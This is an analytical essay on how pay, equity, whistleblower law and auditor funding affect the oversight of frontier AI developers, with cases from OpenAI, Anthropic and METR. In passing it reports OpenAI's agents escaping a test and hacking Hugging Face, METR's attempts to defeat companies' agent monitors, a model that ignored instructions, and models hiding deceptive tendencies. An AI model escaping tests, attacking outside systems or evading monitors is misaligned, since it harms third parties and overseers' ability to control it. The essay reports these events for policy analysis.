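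His resignation is the best example of a warning made credible by the money given up to make it. His post drew more than 115 million views, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. But a report on an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents had alarmed people only days earlier, so it is hard to say how much his sacrifice added. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it sounds, because he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and if his award followed the usual four-year schedule, staying another two months would probably have given him only the first instalment.

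Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for managing catastrophic risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared.

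OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Around the time Robinson left, it cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, which it considered unreliable and which often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. This shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. But customers wouldn't have wanted that model either, so cancelling it was easier than holding back a dangerous model that would sell well.

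Robinson's remedies had little to do with pay. He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, which is partly a matter of hiring and training. He also wanted new science to make sure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. But he thought that OpenAI's pace had made it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Experts hired from other fields would face the same launch dates.

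### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had been arguing for more caution. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

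The most detailed account of OpenAI's firing of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, a news site published details of a new OpenAI model design. Company investigators suspected the three of leaking to an outside safety researcher and asked them to unlock their phones. The investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

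The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

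OpenAI maintains that it did not fire the three safety researchers for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything in the researchers' account. It did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

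The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI was investigating a real leak, and a company can have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. But it had also fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the real reason was a security concern he had taken to the board.

The lack of detail leaves colleagues unsure what they can safely do. If OpenAI had said that the three sent a particular secret document to an outsider, an evaluator could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. Without that explanation, the safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but their reaction would be reasonable even if OpenAI had fired him for a good reason.

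A raise would do little to reassure those colleagues, since it would give them more to lose. Clear rules might help more. In an open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and later signed agreements with embedded assessors. How frankly staff speak to those assessors will depend partly on whether they know what they may share.

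### People who stayed and spoke

Many employees have spoken out without resigning. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, so that safety research could keep up. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang said she was one of 1,386 signatories, who she guessed made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. Several of Coxon's colleagues also endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic.

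Most of the signatories probably owned shares, so owning equity evidently doesn't stop everyone from speaking out. But signing was much less risky than reporting a dangerous result just before a launch, because a company would struggle to punish hundreds of people at once. The letter also asked for rules that would apply to every developer, whereas an evaluator who says that one model isn't ready is asking her own employer to fall behind its rivals, often without colleagues beside her.

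Some researchers get more power from being hard to replace than from their salaries. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes top researchers who can get work anywhere and openly criticise company strategy. Staff say they helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, and OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of them had criticised. OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. If the researchers' account is right, it fits the earlier pay model, in which people with good alternatives have less to fear from being honest. Their experience may not apply to an evaluator who is good at her job but not famous.

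### Why resignations reveal little about those who remain

Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff and ten resign in protest. The other 190 might think the ten were wrong, agree with them but believe they can do more good from inside, or be waiting for their shares to vest. The public couldn't tell which from the resignations alone.

Departures can also make the remaining evaluators less willing, on average, to argue with managers. If the ten who left were the most willing, the average falls even though nobody has changed her mind. Resignations could therefore rise as internal objections fell, and outsiders might wrongly take the drop in objections as a sign that the company had fixed its problems.

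The people who have left also seldom describe the conduct that matters most here, such as a manager punishing an honest report or someone changing a test result. Robinson and Coxon complained instead about speed and competition. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, came a little closer. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, but he did not say that anyone had changed a test result.

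An anonymous survey of current staff would provide better evidence. Boeing has asked its unit members each year whether anyone interfered with their work. An AI developer could ask its evaluators the same question, and whether a manager had ever asked them to reword a finding. It should compare the answers of people whose shares have vested with those still waiting. If those still waiting reported as much pressure but had objected less often, unvested equity would be a likely reason.

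### What interviews with responsible-AI staff add

Interviews can reveal pressures that never lead to a resignation. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI, which covers problems such as bias and lack of transparency. Many described companies that acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. Some did the work on top of their official jobs, and company performance measures often didn't count it.

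Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) report similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The ethics workers they interviewed struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. The workers' results were hard to express in numbers, but their companies rewarded people for meeting numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to do their work. As a result, anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk.

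These studies are small, and the people who agreed to talk may have done so because they were frustrated, so the studies can't show how common such problems are. The interviews also took place before AI developers built large teams to test for catastrophic risks. Safety evaluators now have official jobs and very high salaries, which many of the earlier ethics workers lacked. But Robinson's complaint about launches and the dispute over the preparedness team suggest that some of the old problems remain. Higher pay doesn't enable an evaluator to measure a danger she prevented or keep her team together.

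### Protecting the people who report

California's SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with power to investigate about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to stop her from telling them. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for other, legitimate reasons.

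Under that rule, a company that fired an evaluator shortly after she warned of a catastrophic risk would need a well-documented reason. It would have a harder time justifying the firing by citing a breach of trust that it refused to describe.

The protection is narrow, though. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluator may not know whether a model that writes malware in Welsh could do that much harm. The list of people she may tell also leaves out outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law would not protect her if her employer punished her only for talking to them.

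Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of such a culture include incentives and independence that encourage unbiased assessments, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The code does not set salaries or forbid paying staff in equity. A developer could argue that its evaluators are independent even though most of their wealth is in its shares, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was credible.

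An internal audit department could check whether these promises are kept. The code requires someone to assess the company's risk processes and report to its board, but lets the company choose who. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive could run a small internal team and bring in outside specialists as needed. Auditors could trace a sample of findings from the test logs to the launch decision and check whether anyone had softened or withheld them. They could also check whether evaluators who delayed launches later got worse reviews or smaller share grants.

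Gomez and colleagues expect such reviews of governance to cost less and interfere less with launches than audits of the models themselves. But they cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit might not find a softened report until three more models had come out. They also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founders. If the founders control the board, the auditors would report to the same people who decide when to launch.

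## Would better-paid and better-trained external auditors improve the oversight of AI?

Higher pay would probably help external auditors if it paid for more staff or more testing time, and training could ease the shortage of skills. But in late 2026, developers still choose their auditors, limit what they can see and redact parts of the auditors' reports. A better-paid auditor might therefore find more problems but still be unable to show the public the evidence.

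### Who audits the leading developers

A few small organisations do much of the external auditing of AI. One of the busiest is METR, the nonprofit whose staff investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It also tried to defeat the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each attempt took three weeks and exposed new vulnerabilities.

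METR accepts no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It relies on donations, and donors pledged about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Developers do give METR free use of their models, so although they have no fee to cut, they can still withdraw its access.

Commercial auditors are also entering the field. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and test their safeguards, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping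 other businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic, for which about 30,000 of its staff would train on Claude models. Paying Accenture more for audits wouldn't remove the risk that a harsh report on Claude could hurt that business.

Developers have also wanted a say over how auditors work. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Other ideas under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and banning evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but an auditor with only one client has much more to lose by upsetting that client.

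### Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer so far. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

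OpenAI's four embedded assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks and publish the results | One agreed topic each, such as misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (METR) |
| People and time | Six staff | Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks |
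| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and records for each task |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Access to people may matter as much as access to models, because an employee can tell an assessor which tests the company decided not to run. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo can publish what employees tell it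 only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its job is closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If a company might buy its assessor, the assessment fee is a minor part of the assessor's financial interest.

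Time can also limit an audit more than pay does. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

The clearest recent case of an outside check on a company's own judgement concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is ready for them. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low.

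METR then examined internal data for 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On 5 November it said that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It estimated that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

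Anthropic's and METR's numbers measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the pace of progress in two periods. METR's October estimate also covered models that Anthropic finished training after the August report. METR's separate review of that report, for which it read both the public and the private versions, is stronger evidence.

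According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they probably weren't just confirming what they already believed. The reason Anthropic's in-house report was milder is less clear. Anthropic's staff may have softened it, or they may have honestly read uncertain data differently. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

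METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. After the November review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models, so METR may not have prompted it.

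Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, since faster rivals would make the danger worse, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. It would help to give an official oversight body the full findings even when the public gets a summary, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

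### The case for auditors whom the developer pays and hosts

METR could not have made this finding from outside, because much of the evidence came from unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that trusted evaluators can examine what it withholds. Evaluators inside the company can also do much more than an auditor who arrives a week before launch, because they can watch a model during training and question the people who make decisions about it.

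Company funding is also quicker to arrange than a public fund, which needs a law, an administrator and a way to collect fees. Developers can pay enough to attract scarce specialists, while government salary caps might drive them away. Waiting for a fully independent system means accepting weaker outside checks on the models that developers build in the meantime.

These are good arguments for letting auditors into the company and for accepting its money for now, but they do not show that the developer should choose the auditor or approve the report. A company could give an auditor a desk and full access even if someone else had chosen her.

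### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors rely on the rating, but the bond's issuer usually pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), set up by the US government, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models of the housing market also contributed to the bad ratings, so better training might have prevented some of them.

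An earlier change at the credit rating agencies gives better evidence on whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The difference disappeared once S&P began charging issuers too, and S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring higher fees. The agencies may have changed in other ways during those years, but a sudden change in analysts' skill would not easily explain this pattern.

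Letting a developer choose among auditors can do harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can consult three auditors and publish the best result has a 66% chance of getting an unsafe model cleared. Training that halved each auditor's error rate to 15% would reduce this to 39%, still higher than the 30% chance with one untrained auditor whom the developer could not replace.

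### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low one.

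Groves and co-authors (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law didn't make clear which tools it covered or who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors often struggled to get the data they needed. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common each problem was. In a separate study, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

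Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, perhaps because job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. Better-trained auditors could have improved the reports that employers commissioned, but would not have helped where employers commissioned none.

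### Separating the auditor's pay from the developer

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund whose administrator chooses, assigns and pays the auditors. The administrator would have its own governance, with no seats for developers or auditors. A developer could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original auditor could block.

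There are precedents for most of this. American public companies pay compulsory fees that fund the body overseeing their auditors, and drug companies help fund the government's review of their products through fees. Random assignment and central payment were also part of the reform that made Gujarat's factory auditors more accurate. But the fund would need powers over auditors' access as well as their pay. If a developer could refuse to show an assigned auditor its unreleased models, the auditor would be independent but poorly informed. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that auditors be allowed to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

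They would also bar people from auditing a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares. This removes one conflict of interest, but an auditor may also hope for a job at the company. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI developers and auditors. Higher pay could help attract auditors who would otherwise be put off by having to wait a year before taking a developer's salary and shares.

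Another proposal is to ban auditors from selling advice on fixing the problems they find. Since 2002, American law has restricted which other services financial auditors may sell to their audit clients, partly because those services can bring in more money than the audit. The ban Kalkar and colleagues propose would cover only advice to the developer under assessment, so Accenture could still earn money by helping other businesses use Claude. A rule that considered the auditor's whole commercial relationship with the developer would be more protective, but it would exclude some of the largest firms.

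### Rewarding auditors for staying vigilant

A fund would still have to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses a mathematical model in which AI companies and private regulators copy whichever strategies pay best. It compares a bounty, which the government pays only when a regulator catches unsafe conduct, with a "vigilant incentive", which the government pays unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

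A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a vigilant audit costs $1 million and catches all unsafe conduct, while a lax audit costs nothing and catches none. The reward is $2 million, and the government eventually discovers every miss. The table gives the auditor's profit.

| How the company behaves | Auditor | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careless | Vigilant | $1 million | $1 million |
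| Always careless | Lax | $0 | $0 |
| Careful only with a vigilant auditor | Vigilant | −$1 million | $1 million |
| Careful only with a vigilant auditor | Lax | $0 | $0 |
| Always careful | Vigilant | −$1 million | $1 million |
| Always careful | Lax | $0 | $2 million |

The bounty fails when companies adapt to their auditors. A vigilant auditor makes the company behave, finds nothing and loses money, so auditors learn to be lax and the company can be careless again. The vigilant incentive pays vigilant auditors for keeping the company careful, but auditors do best by being lax if the company would have behaved well anyway.

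The result also depends on what share of misses the government discovers. If the company adapts, a vigilant auditor makes g − c, where g is the reward and c is the cost of a vigilant audit. A lax auditor makes g(1 − r) on average, where r is the chance that the government discovers the miss. Vigilance pays better only if r is greater than c/g. If a vigilant audit costs $1 million, the government has to discover more than half of all misses when the reward is $2 million, but only more than a tenth when it is $10 million. Higher pay does improve oversight in this case, as in the deterrence model for officials, because auditors lose the reward if their carelessness is discovered.

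The scheme requires someone to establish that an auditor missed a problem that a competent one would have found. Repeat tests could show this for hacking scores, but hardly for a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The model also assumes that companies can tell how vigilant their auditor is. No known trial has tested the scheme on real AI auditors. Still, it supports Kalkar and colleagues' view that auditors should not earn more for finding more failures. They would instead pay auditors for following an agreed plan and penalise them if a later review finds their work deficient.

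### Finding and training enough auditors

Good rules on auditors' pay achieve little if too few people can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Many share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things. Training people from fields such as computer security, medicine or accident investigation would increase the number of evaluators, and might bring in people who look for different problems.

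The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are companies' procedures for managing their AI. An auditor who meets the standard should be able to check whether a developer follows its own approval process, but meeting it doesn't show that she could find a hidden tendency to deceive in a model.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a professional certificate for evaluators, which holders would have to renew periodically. Nobody has yet set the criteria or created a body to issue it. The certificate should not rest on academic degrees alone, since degrees did little to ensure good factory audits.

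A proficiency test measures performance directly by giving evaluators cases where the organisers know the right answer. It reveals more if it is blind, meaning that evaluators don't know which of their cases are tests. A crime laboratory in Houston has shown that blind testing is possible. Between 2015 and 2018, its analysts completed 901 blind cases and recognised only 51 as tests, according to Callan Hundl and colleagues (2020).

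In AI, models with deliberately planted problems could serve as the hidden test cases. If an auditor believed that such a model was a real candidate for release, the test could also show whether she reported the danger plainly to a paying client. An open examination can't show that, because an auditor who knows she is being tested will be honest with the examiner. Blind tests would need the developer's help, though, and an embedded assessor who can read a model's training records might quickly discover that the problem was planted.

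A test also needs enough cases to distinguish good auditors from weak ones. Suppose a good auditor finds the planted problem in 80% of cases, a weak one finds it in 60%, and the pass mark is 70%. With ten cases, about 88% of good auditors would pass, but so would 38% of weak ones. With 40 cases, about 96% of good auditors and 13% of weak ones would pass. Each case could take days, so adding up an auditor's results over several years might be more practical than holding one long exam.

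### What the new laws require

American lawmakers have begun to regulate AI auditors, often calling them independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning bodies officially designated to assess AI systems. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Competence | Independence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Auditors must be "competent" | Auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier developers | Large frontier developers must have an audit every year from 2028 |
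| California SB 813 (enacted) | A state agency designates IVOs that show expertise and documented methods | IVOs must show independence | No developer has to use an IVO |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Registration alone does not establish independence | The state will know who is offering audits |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | IVOs need a licence through the Department of Commerce | Assessors come from outside the developer | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months |
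| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | A federal AI centre would license IVOs | Assessors come from outside the developer | Audits twice a year; IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |

Illinois law requires an audit but names no body to decide which auditors are competent, while California will designate competent auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. A developer could sensibly meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an auditor that California has designated, but it would still be choosing its own auditor.

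The definition of "financially independent" could matter a great deal. If it only bars auditors from holding shares in the developers they audit, a firm that earns most of its income from one developer might still qualify. A stricter definition could limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. That would favour large firms with other business, since a small specialist might have only two or three possible clients.

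Even the twice-yearly audits in the federal proposals could lag behind new releases. Immunity from lawsuits would stop developers from suing honest auditors, but it would also protect careless auditors.

Much less is settled about what happens after a bad report. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. If an auditor found that a model wrote working malware but could not show that a catastrophe was imminent, the auditor would have to rely on the developer to fix the problem.
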